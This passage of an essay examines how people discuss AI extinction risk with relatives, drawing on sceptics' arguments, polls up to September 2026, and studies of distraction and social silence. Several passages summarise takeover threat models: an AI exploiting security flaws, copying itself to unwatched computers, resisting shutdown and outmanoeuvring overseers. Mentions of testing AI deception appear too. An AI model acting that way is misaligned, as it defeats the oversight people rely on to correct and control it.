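Soares runs an institute devoted to the subject, so officials who have dinner with him expect to hear about it. A nephew at a birthday party lacks that standing, and his relatives remember his previous enthusiasms. If he asks his uncle, "What do you know that the Nobel laureates don't?", his uncle can point out that Yann LeCun disagrees with them. Several readers of the essay disliked this appeal to authority. One said that it looks suspicious when someone has asked for an explanation, and that a speaker has to be able to give one. The best answer in the thread was that when experts disagree about whether there is a danger, most people reasonably conclude that there might be one. That justifies the nephew's worry, but it comes nowhere near showing that extinction is likely.

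The endorsers also read a book that its authors had spent more than a year revising, and a confident person is easier to take in writing than face to face. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, complains that Yudkowsky often talks in live conversation as if to idiots and visibly doesn't listen, but says that the book avoids this. Some commenters on an essay by Soares concluded that his manner had put people off too, based on a tweet about him that someone posted there. He didn't remember the occasion, but guessed that his confident tone might have come across as a bid for status. He has said that by courage he means naming the real problem, and that arrogance can cause a backlash. The distinction between courage and arrogance is sound, but a nervous speaker may find it hard to maintain in the middle of an argument.

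The advice can still help inexperienced speakers. One reader thanked Soares because the essay had helped them stop thinking they had to understand everything about AI before saying they were deeply worried. Speakers who admit what they can't explain are also less likely to sound scripted.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that neither the cautious nor the blunt want to adjust their message for publicity, yet each camp believes the message it already prefers is also the better publicity, a coincidence that should make both uneasy. One of Soares's critics in the comments thought his advice might be right for him because it suits his personality, and perhaps for many of the people they both know. A shy nephew who copies Soares's manner as well as his message may sound less sincere than he would in his own words.

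## The view that doubt is reasonable and the warnings can do harm

Many listeners think their doubt is the right response, though advice about speaking gradually or plainly usually treats it as an obstacle. Some find the claim that AI could cause human extinction too speculative to act on. Others think it draws attention from harm AI already does, or have heard too many failed prophecies of doom to believe another. Some also see no point in frightening relatives who can't do anything about the danger, an objection that applies even if the danger is real.

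### A claim too speculative to act on

Andrew Ng had many worries about AI when he wrote *Existential Risk?* in June 2023, including bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but he doubted the risk of extinction. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who said that a large, quiet majority of people in AI were building useful software and did not share the views of the loud group that talks about existential risk. The AI Impacts survey of the same year, with its median answer of 5%, only partly supports Manning.

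The argument that AI could cause human extinction has several steps, and a sceptic needs to reject only one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces two well-known warnings from that year to the same chain: AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have goals that are lethal to people. If a listener gives each step a one-in-five chance, assuming the previous step has happened, the whole chain has a 0.8% chance. She can therefore take every step seriously and still think extinction unlikely. But 0.8% is still a one-in-125 chance that everyone dies, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

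In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) examined how people reach low estimates. They studied guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-form interview show popular with AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and conclusions and to fill in unstated premises. The paper's revised version compares 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The table gives four of the more common optimistic arguments, with replies drawn from pessimistic guests.

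| Starting point | How the argument runs | Guests who made it | A pessimist's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | AI is still narrow, and general intelligence may need major breakthroughs, so catastrophe is not close | 10 | Investment and larger systems can bring superhuman AI before adequate safeguards exist |
| People are the danger | AI is a tool with no will of its own, so the harm comes from those who use it for surveillance, weapons or manipulation | 8 | Malicious people become more dangerous with AI, and this adds to the risk from AI itself |
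| AI has no urge to dominate | Natural selection gave humans that urge, but people design AI, so it has no motive to attack them | 5 | An AI with some quite different goal may still seek resources and resist shutdown in order to achieve it |
| People can keep control | Societies already restrain powerful agents with laws and safeguards, and operators can unplug a machine | 4 | A much more intelligent system could predict and outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it |

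A speaker can discuss each of these arguments about AI without questioning the listener's character. Yann LeCun expects engineers to build a system as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go, much as they made turbojets safer over decades. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because software that rewrites itself would have to stay free of bugs indefinitely. Truong and colleagues trace the dispute to whether progress will be slow enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether it helps that people have always found countermeasures to new technology if the first failure could leave no chance to recover.

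Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and the paper finds little disagreement about moral values in the wider debate. Someone who accuses a sceptical brother of not caring about his children has therefore probably misunderstood him. But the guests are an unusual group, mostly male and many of them famous, and language models did most of the sorting. Fridman recorded the interviews between 2018 and April 2025, so some claims about what AI cannot do may be out of date.

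On the podcast, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made much the same objection as Heidy Khlaaf, that the arguments for extinction risk contain nothing anyone can test. In another episode, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a fairly specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet, copies itself to computers that nobody is watching, and improves itself until it can kill everyone. Researchers can test whether an AI deceives its operators or exploits security flaws, but they can't safely test the last step. So Andreessen's objection is too broad, though a listener may still accept evidence for the early steps and doubt the last one. The conversation will probably go better if both people say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

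*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from a principle of risk management, that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. Its author is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and is openly sympathetic to the warnings. The principle is sound, and people apply it when they insure a house, but it doesn't settle how much a listener should do or how to choose among all the conceivable disasters. A sceptic who agrees that a few hundred specialists should study the problem has already accepted the principle, and may still see no reason to change his own plans.

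### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Ng's letter quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who called AI doomsaying a huge distraction from real harms such as discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Ng also worried that regulators would have less time for privacy, transparency and competition law if they spent it stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing. He noted that technology companies would find privacy, transparency and competition law less convenient subjects.

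Bender and Ng describe different kinds of distraction. The public might care less about present harms after hearing about extinction, or institutions might move time and money away from addressing them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in PNAS as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

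One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductory texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, another about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

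The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so, even if they had just read the extinction headlines. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

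In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes doesn't seem to have been hoping for a result that favored people who warn about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the results, in which she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom".

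These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. But the participants had signed up to answer surveys, and they saw only a handful of headlines in one sitting. Someone whose flatmate brings up extinction every week might react differently. The experiments also cannot show what happens to public money or regulators' time.

Evidence on institutions is less direct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that talk of existential risk turns politicians' attention to the future and away from current harms. It concludes that this is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and in some cases has grown. That is reassuring, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large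 Language Models* (2026) treats the matter as unsettled. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible, and says that Hoes and Gilardi leave open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulation.

Distraction is easier to see in a private conversation. If an illustrator says she has lost her best client to an image generator, and her brother replies that AI may kill everyone, he has changed the subject. She may be no less worried about her income, but still feel that he wasn't listening. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. They can, but her brother would be wise to discuss the lost client first.

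### Failed prophecies and old panics

Many listeners have heard predictions of the end of the world before. Ng agreed with Andreessen's argument that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. The examples, taken from a website that collects them, included fears that novels would corrupt the young, that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Ng added that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned of existential risk from AI about ten years earlier, and that the new fears felt similar to him.

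The argument is a reasonable place to start. A listener who can't judge the technical case can still ask how often alarms of this kind have turned out to be true, and if they rarely have, she should want unusually good evidence. A sincere and intelligent speaker may not impress her, since earlier alarms had sincere and intelligent supporters too.

But her estimate depends on which alarms she counts. A website about foolish panics will leave out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the people who worried were right. Ng himself noticed that the AI warnings, unlike the earlier ones, now had the support of prominent scientists. The fear that elevators caused brain fever would be harder to dismiss if leading elevator engineers had shared it.

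Nobody could remember a prophecy of human extinction coming true, because no one would be left to remember it. People would therefore find that every past prophecy of extinction had failed, whether such warnings were usually foolish or occasionally right. This weakens the argument that past failures are a reason to doubt the new warning, but it gives no reason to believe that warning. It also doesn't excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters, which would have left witnesses.

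How fair the comparison is depends partly on how speakers talk about dates. If a man told his sister in 2023 that they had two years left, she is entitled to bring it up now. Someone who puts the chance at 10% within a decade is saying that people will probably still be alive at the end of it. Survival would hardly test that estimate, so Khlaaf's complaint applies again. A speaker can partly meet it by making a shorter-term prediction that the listener can check, such as what AI systems will be able to do in a year.

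### Explaining the believer

A listener can also skip the claim and explain why someone would believe it. Truong and colleagues found a few guests who did this. Their catalogue contains about a hundred optimistic chains of reasoning on extinction risk, and four of them are largely about the believers:

- Two attribute the fear to a century of stories about robot takeovers and to people's habit of treating robots as human and overestimating their intelligence.
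- One attributes it to status. Prominent men in science are used to being the smartest person around, and a smarter machine threatens that position.
- One compares talk of doom to a new religion, because believers who are asked how AI would kill everyone make something up.

Attributing concern about AI to fiction or status cannot show that AI is safe. Someone may fear AI because they saw *The Terminator* as a child, and AI may still be dangerous. Fiction probably explains some people's fears, since four of the pessimistic chains in the same catalogue involve a hostile uprising like those in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. It is still unclear how much human-like descriptions of AI contribute to such fears, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls for more research.

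*Big Bang, Low Bar* reports that critics quoted by the *Washington Post* in 2023 said claims about AI extinction risk "sound closer to a religion than research". This could mean that the person giving the warning can't explain how AI could kill people, or only that he sounds like a preacher. The first is a real objection, because a speaker who invents an explanation on the spot gives the listener some reason to doubt the case. The speaker can meet it by giving a mechanism or admitting that he doesn't have one. If the complaint is only about how he sounds, it contains no argument for him to answer.

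A speaker's motives matter when he asks people to take his word for something. If a nephew says, "Trust me, I've read a lot about this", his uncle can fairly ask what he has been reading and whether he has been wrong before. Once the nephew sets out an argument, his uncle should judge the argument. Critics often say that talk of extinction serves the financial interests of technology companies, which is a good reason to be careful with an executive's warning but not to distrust a relative who has nothing to sell.

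Believers also try to explain why their opponents disagree. Six of the pessimistic guests blamed complacency, self-censorship, denial or motivated reasoning. The optimists devoted slightly fewer chains to explaining believers, but their collection was also somewhat smaller. PauseAI's talk of denial has the same weakness, because even if some sceptics are in denial, that can't show that LeCun is wrong about guardrails. Perhaps both sides explain each other's views this way more often at home, where nobody is recording and people know each other's weak spots.

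Ridicule can express an objection to the argument or simply dismiss the person making it. One optimistic guest argued that the standard story contradicts itself, because it needs an AI brilliant enough to cure cancer and too stupid to notice that a cure shouldn't kill the patients. Someone could make the same point at dinner by asking whether the robot doctor plans to bill the corpses. The speaker can reply that a system might understand what people wanted and still pursue something else. "You need to get out more" is only about the speaker, so it leaves him no claim about AI to answer. He can usually tell the difference by trying to restate the joke as a plain objection. If he can, he should answer the objection, and it may help to laugh first.

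### Listeners who can do nothing about it

The forum commenter who asked why a mother-in-law needed to know meant the question seriously. The commenter compared dangerous AI to nuclear war and to research that makes viruses more harmful, and did not object to recruiting more people to work on the problem full time.

The objection that warnings can do harm is hard to dismiss, because a better argument for the risk doesn't answer it. Suppose a man warns his mother-in-law about the risk, and she believes him. Even if he is right, she will still go to work, look after her grandchildren and pay the gas bill. If the warning changes nothing she does, she has lost some peace of mind and gained nothing. If he is wrong, she has lost the same peace of mind because of his mistake.

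The usual reply is that public concern makes politicians pay attention, which fits what politicians told the AI safety volunteer. The person who had asked the forum for advice added that an artist can say what kind of future she wants just as well as a machine learning researcher can, and that other countries might trust a government more if its citizens clearly cared about safety. Nuclear war may be a poor example for the commenter to use, since ordinary people have marched and voted over it for decades without knowing how to build a bomb.

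These replies make a stronger case for warning a population than for warning one person. A mother-in-law, for example, adds about as much pressure as a single vote. The case for telling her is much stronger if the speaker has something to ask of her, such as a letter to her representative, and she is likely to write one. It is weaker if she is ill, or up all night with a new baby, and nothing will be lost by waiting a month.

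The political reply also leaves out that people often speak up because they don't like being alone with a frightening thought, as the person who wrote to the forum admitted. That is a good reason to talk to family, but it calls for a different conversation. Häggström wanted a verdict from his friends, but someone who mainly wants company can say so, and a mother-in-law can keep them company without deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

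## Whether listeners share the worry, and whether speakers know it

In the autumn of 2026, there is a good chance that a relative would tell a pollster she already worries about AI extinction risk, though she may go for weeks without thinking about it. People who warn a relative about the risk usually assume that the worry will be new to her, and they won't find out whether it is unless one of them raises the subject.

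### Polls on human survival

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned, while 11% are not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

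Earlier that month, the London research firm Public First had polled 2,064 adults online for the news organisation Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* leads with the combined 63%. Listeners on the right or the left may have seen the result, since The Blaze is conservative and Common Dreams is progressive.

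Older polls found less concern. In April 2023 and again that November, YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 that used almost the same words.

| Date | Pollster | US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
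| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 | The same | 43% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Reported by MarketingProfs | 1,110 | Almost the same | 36% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | 2,064 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
| 24–27 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

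Concern seems to have doubled in two years. Some of the rise is probably real, since the September polls followed Coxon's resignation and a lot of alarming news. But the newer questions are also easier to agree with, because someone can worry that AI could threaten human survival without worrying that it will end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a closer comparison. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Even the figure for liberals is lower than Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country.

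The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that people might answer YouGov's question according to how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks extinction would be dreadful but practically impossible could honestly answer "very concerned". Rethink Priorities therefore asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 about likelihood alone. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov had asked about likelihood without setting a deadline, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. A speaker who expects a catastrophe by 2035 therefore can't assume that everyone in the 73% shares that view.

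Listeners may also worry about a different danger from the one the speaker means. When asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. A father who says he is very concerned may be thinking of terrorists or a hostile government, while his daughter means AI acting on its own, and they could talk for some time before either noticed the difference.

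ControlAI and Soares both suggest answering doubters by telling them that the heads of AI companies are worried. But 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those people, including 45% who had none. Some listeners may find it more convincing when an executive admits that his own product is dangerous, but others will suspect a sales pitch. A speaker who opens with the executives has to deal with that suspicion before getting to the risk.

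Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. So the man whose mother-in-law might write to her representative probably doesn't have to persuade her that rules are a good idea. She could support them because of job losses or scams, and he could ask her to write without settling whether AI will kill everyone.

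### Politics at the table

Until recently, a speaker could not guess much about a relative's view of AI from how the relative voted. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said they were more concerned. The parties were level by 2025, and by June 2026 it was 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

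The gap is wider on other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Yet in Politico's poll the most alarmed group was the same size on each side, with 17% thinking AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A conservative uncle is now somewhat less likely to be worried than a liberal aunt, but the difference is too small to predict what either will say. The larger danger is that he will come to see the subject as a liberal cause, as has happened with climate change.

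### Concern that seldom comes to mind

Polls about AI in general show broad unease that has little to do with extinction. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Four in ten expected AI to affect society negatively over the next twenty years, and 31% expected it to affect them personally in a negative way. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

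A smaller study found a wider gap between people's concern for society and their concern for themselves. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, recruited 403 Americans in October 2025. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Of the participants, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

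That gap suggests that most people were not thinking about extinction. An AI that killed everyone would kill the respondents too, so anyone who had that in mind should be about as worried for themselves as for society. People who expect AI to harm society but not them are more likely to be thinking of fake videos or other people's jobs. The software engineer who was calmer about an AI takeover than about his own job may also have been separating the risk to society from the risk to himself.

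The participants in the Clearer Thinking study then rated sixteen concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence fell in a broad middle group, and the possibility that AIs might suffer came last by a clear margin. On average, people were at least "somewhat concerned" about every item except AI suffering. This may reflect the survey format as much as actual worry, because people asked to rate a danger they have just read about will seldom say it doesn't bother them.

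Answers in people's own words avoid that problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed a survey in which 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. When Pew asked those adults why, the most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. Another 18% mentioned inaccurate information, and 17% mentioned losing control of AI. That last group is about one adult in ten, and some of them may have meant weak regulation rather than human extinction.

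Yam also said that AI is "not front of mind" for most people. When Pew asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third of respondents weren't sure. She compared them to undecided voters, who may settle on a view as the news changes. A speaker who talks to one of them about AI is partly helping them form an opinion.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities measured salience more directly by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In the same month, 46% told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many of them must have worried about it little in their daily lives.

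Familiarity has grown since then. About half of the adults in Pew's February 2026 survey had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and about a quarter used chatbots every day. Worry has changed less, with 52% telling Pew they were more concerned than excited in both 2023 and June 2026. The June figure predates the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, so daily worry may well be higher now. Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show whether it is, because it measures how people answer a question about human survival, not how often they think about it unprompted. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American political magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to make AI salient to the public.

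When Gottfried and colleagues asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. The shift away from science fiction helps speakers. Gradualists warn that newcomers will think of *The Terminator*, and Yam was struck by how many people brought up that film when they explained their fears. But a speaker in 2026 is now more likely to face a listener who pictures something that writes birthday poems and gets dates wrong, and who can't see how it would hurt anybody.

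### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a cousin who works in AI would be the most receptive listener in the family. The team surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, with an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. They then sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

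| Main worry | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3.4% figure to argue that existential risk gets too much attention. They also criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for the probability of catastrophe. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher could think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The open question measured which concerns researchers mention unprompted, while AI Impacts measured what they say when asked about extinction. The public shows the same pattern.

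The survey has some weaknesses. Fewer than one in ten of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the social effects of AI. Three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, although companies build the most advanced systems. The answers are also more than two years old.

Still, researchers are more positive about AI than the public in other surveys. In the 2024 survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in 2023. Yam reported that 76% of the AI experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of US adults. She noted that people who expected harm might not have stayed in the field.

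The cousin's view of where AI is going may matter more than his job. About half of the researchers O'Donovan surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, is inevitable. Of these, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. So it might be more useful to ask him where he thinks the technology is going than whether he is scared. A speaker can fairly tell the family that many AI researchers put the risk of extinction well above zero, but it would be misleading to say that this is what most of them worry about.

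### Why worried people keep quiet

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who proposed the theory of the spiral of silence, thought that people who believe they are outnumbered keep quiet because they fear isolation. To test this, a researcher has to learn what someone thinks, what they believe most of the group thinks and how willing they are to speak. Counting what people say in public isn't enough, because it misses the opinions of those who stay silent.

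Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, did this with members of political communities on Reddit. Their analysis covers 439 responses on contentious topics, such as abortion rights and military spending, from 58 people in twelve communities. Participants picked the view they agreed with and rated how far most members would share it. Then they imagined a relevant post on which nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to express it under their main account.

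People were likely to speak 47.2% of the time when they thought they were in the majority, but only 27.9% of the time when they thought they were in the minority. That large drop is a better measure of the spiral of silence than the 72.1% of the time that people who thought they were in the minority were likely to stay silent, because most people kept quiet either way, as most people on the internet do. People were more willing to voice a minority view in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts.

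These are predictions by a small group of Reddit users about what they would do, and families differ from Reddit in ways that could push the result in either direction. Someone who annoys a forum can leave it, but he will keep seeing his family. On the other hand, his family already knows him well and is unlikely to cut him off for worrying about AI. Colleagues can also affect a person's pay. The theory allows for a "hard core" of people who speak up whatever others think, such as committed doomers who keep raising the subject with their families.

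Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people in a group misjudge what the others think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. In a survey they published in 1931, most white members of American college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities. They kept voting against admission because each believed that most of the others objected. To measure pluralistic ignorance, researchers ask everyone in a group what they think and what they suppose the others think, then compare the average guess with the group's actual views.

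People also tend to assume that others resemble them, which psychologists call false consensus. The two errors can occur together. Suppose 60% of a town worries about AI, but the worried residents guess that 40% do and the rest guess 20%. Each group's guess leans towards its own view, yet even the worried residents underestimate how many people share their worry.

People misjudge others' views for different reasons across a country than in a room. Nobody can observe a whole country, so people judge it by its most visible members, who often have the strongest views. Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4% of the political links posted to Reddit's largest politics forum leaned liberal, though only 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. Someone who judges public opinion on AI by online arguments will mostly hear from people who enjoy arguing about it.

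Students who don't understand a lecture look around, see no raised hands and conclude that the others have followed it, when the others are doing the same. Relatives at a dinner table mislead each other in the same way. Each takes the others' calm faces as a sign that they aren't worried, while keeping his own face calm.

### The smoke-filled room

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three students sat together with no actors, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* summarizes Latané and Darley's later explanation that in such cases each bystander is alarmed, but assumes the others have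 stayed put because they have decided that nothing is wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that, besides warning of a fire, an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent signal before AI became dangerous, so people who waited for one would wait too long.

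The comparison fits the social side of the problem. A nephew who sees no alarm on his relatives' faces learns very little from that, since they may look calm because he does. The comparison also explains why the Center for AI Safety wanted its 2023 statement to create common knowledge.

The students in the experiment could see the smoke and could have walked over to the vent, but nobody at a dinner table can check whether a future AI will be lethal. Some relatives are calm because they have considered the claim and don't believe it. The experiment can't show whether a particular group is calm because its members are misreading each other or because there is no danger. Yudkowsky's argument explains how people might ignore a real danger, but it gives a sceptic no reason to think that this one is real.

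### Six relatives and a joke

Small differences in people's willingness to speak up can decide whether anyone does. Suppose six relatives at a dinner are all worried about AI, but each will say so only after a certain number of the others have. Sociologists call that number a threshold.

| Relative | Speaks after | If Ruth starts | If Ruth starts and someone mocks her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 other | Starts | Starts |
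| Tom | 1 other | Second | Second |
| Priya | 2 others | Third | Silent (now needs 4) |
| Colin | 3 others | Fourth | Silent |
| Maya | 4 others | Fifth | Silent |
| Hal | 5 others | Sixth | Silent |

If everyone waits until enough others have spoken, nobody begins, because even Ruth and Tom need one person to go first. A guest would conclude that the family doesn't care about AI, and each of the six would conclude that they were alone in worrying. But if Ruth has a glass of wine and speaks anyway, Tom joins her. Two speakers are enough for Priya, and her remark is enough for Colin. Maya and Hal follow. All six have now said they are worried, though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

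Now suppose someone makes a joke after Ruth speaks, and it raises Priya's threshold from two to four. Tom still speaks, but Priya no longer does. Colin needs three voices and has heard only two, so he stays quiet, and so do Maya and Hal. Ruth goes home believing that only one of her five relatives agrees with her, although all five do and the joke raised only Priya's threshold.

The outcome depends greatly on who the joke silences. If it had silenced Hal, the other five would still have spoken. The process can also restart if a friend of the family then says that she worries too. Colin has now heard three people, so he speaks. Four voices are enough for Maya and even for Priya, and Hal speaks last.

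In real families, people care who has spoken as well as how many, and some relatives are not worried at all. The example assumes that everyone agrees, so it can't show that silent relatives usually do. It does show that the number of people who speak is a poor guide to the number who are worried, and that Ruth could badly misjudge her family after one unlucky evening.

### Whether people misjudge one another about AI

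People who favour plain speech often believe that speakers underestimate how worried their listeners are. Soares's dinner guests made that mistake with the elected official. But in a US survey by Rethink Priorities in April 2023, respondents overestimated what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Their average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while the estimate from respondents' own answers was 9%.

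Rethink Priorities interpreted this result cautiously. Some people may have hidden their own belief for fear of seeming unhinged, in which case the true share was above 9% and the guesses were more accurate than they look. Others may have overestimated, or struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question. The poll also predates the 2023 statement. It concerned strangers across a country, so a person's guess about their own brother could be much more accurate, or much less.

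Climate research has found that people greatly underestimate others' support for action, which is the direction of error Soares would expect. Powdthavee and Geiger's *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) uses a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, which Peter Andre and colleagues had analysed in 2024. Worldwide, 69% would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people believed that only 43% would. The gap was about 13 percentage points in France and 44 in Guinea. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported in 2022 that 66–80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guess was only 37–43%.

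The AI poll gives a reason for caution about applying the climate numbers to AI and telling a nervous speaker that the whole table secretly agrees. Its respondents overestimated how many people held an uncommon belief, while respondents to the climate surveys underestimated support for things that most people supported. People who aren't sure of a percentage may avoid extreme answers, which would produce some of both errors. But this can't explain all of the climate gap, because respondents guessed that fewer than half of people supported things that a clear majority did.

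If the same thing happens with AI, a speaker probably underestimates how many of his relatives would say they were concerned about human survival, because that is now a majority view and fairly new. He may well overestimate how many expect AI to kill everyone within ten years. Soares's advice therefore suits a speaker who says "I'm worried about where this is going" better than one who says "we'll all be dead by 2036", since few listeners are likely to share the second view.

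The climate gap also had decades to develop. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* attributes part of it to the media attention that climate change deniers receive. People who dismiss AI extinction risk get attention too, but so do Hinton, Yudkowsky and the heads of AI companies, and a listener who sees a lot of them may overestimate how worried the country is. Powdthavee and Geiger note mixed evidence on whether telling people the true figures changes what they do, though doing so seems to work best where the gap is large.

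A speaker can find out what six relatives think by asking each of them separately, while washing up or on a drive, whether AI ever worries them and how often they think about it. If Ruth had done this, Hal could have told her the truth without waiting for five other people. It is better to ask before giving an opinion, because relatives who know that the speaker is frightened may agree out of kindness, as Häggström's friends did.

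## How wording, speaker and setting change the response

Two studies seem to support opposite advice about what to say to relatives who are worried about AI. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk did worse than five other themes. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who spent an hour on the subject at Harvard considered catastrophe more likely afterward.

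### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed people from five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025, then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

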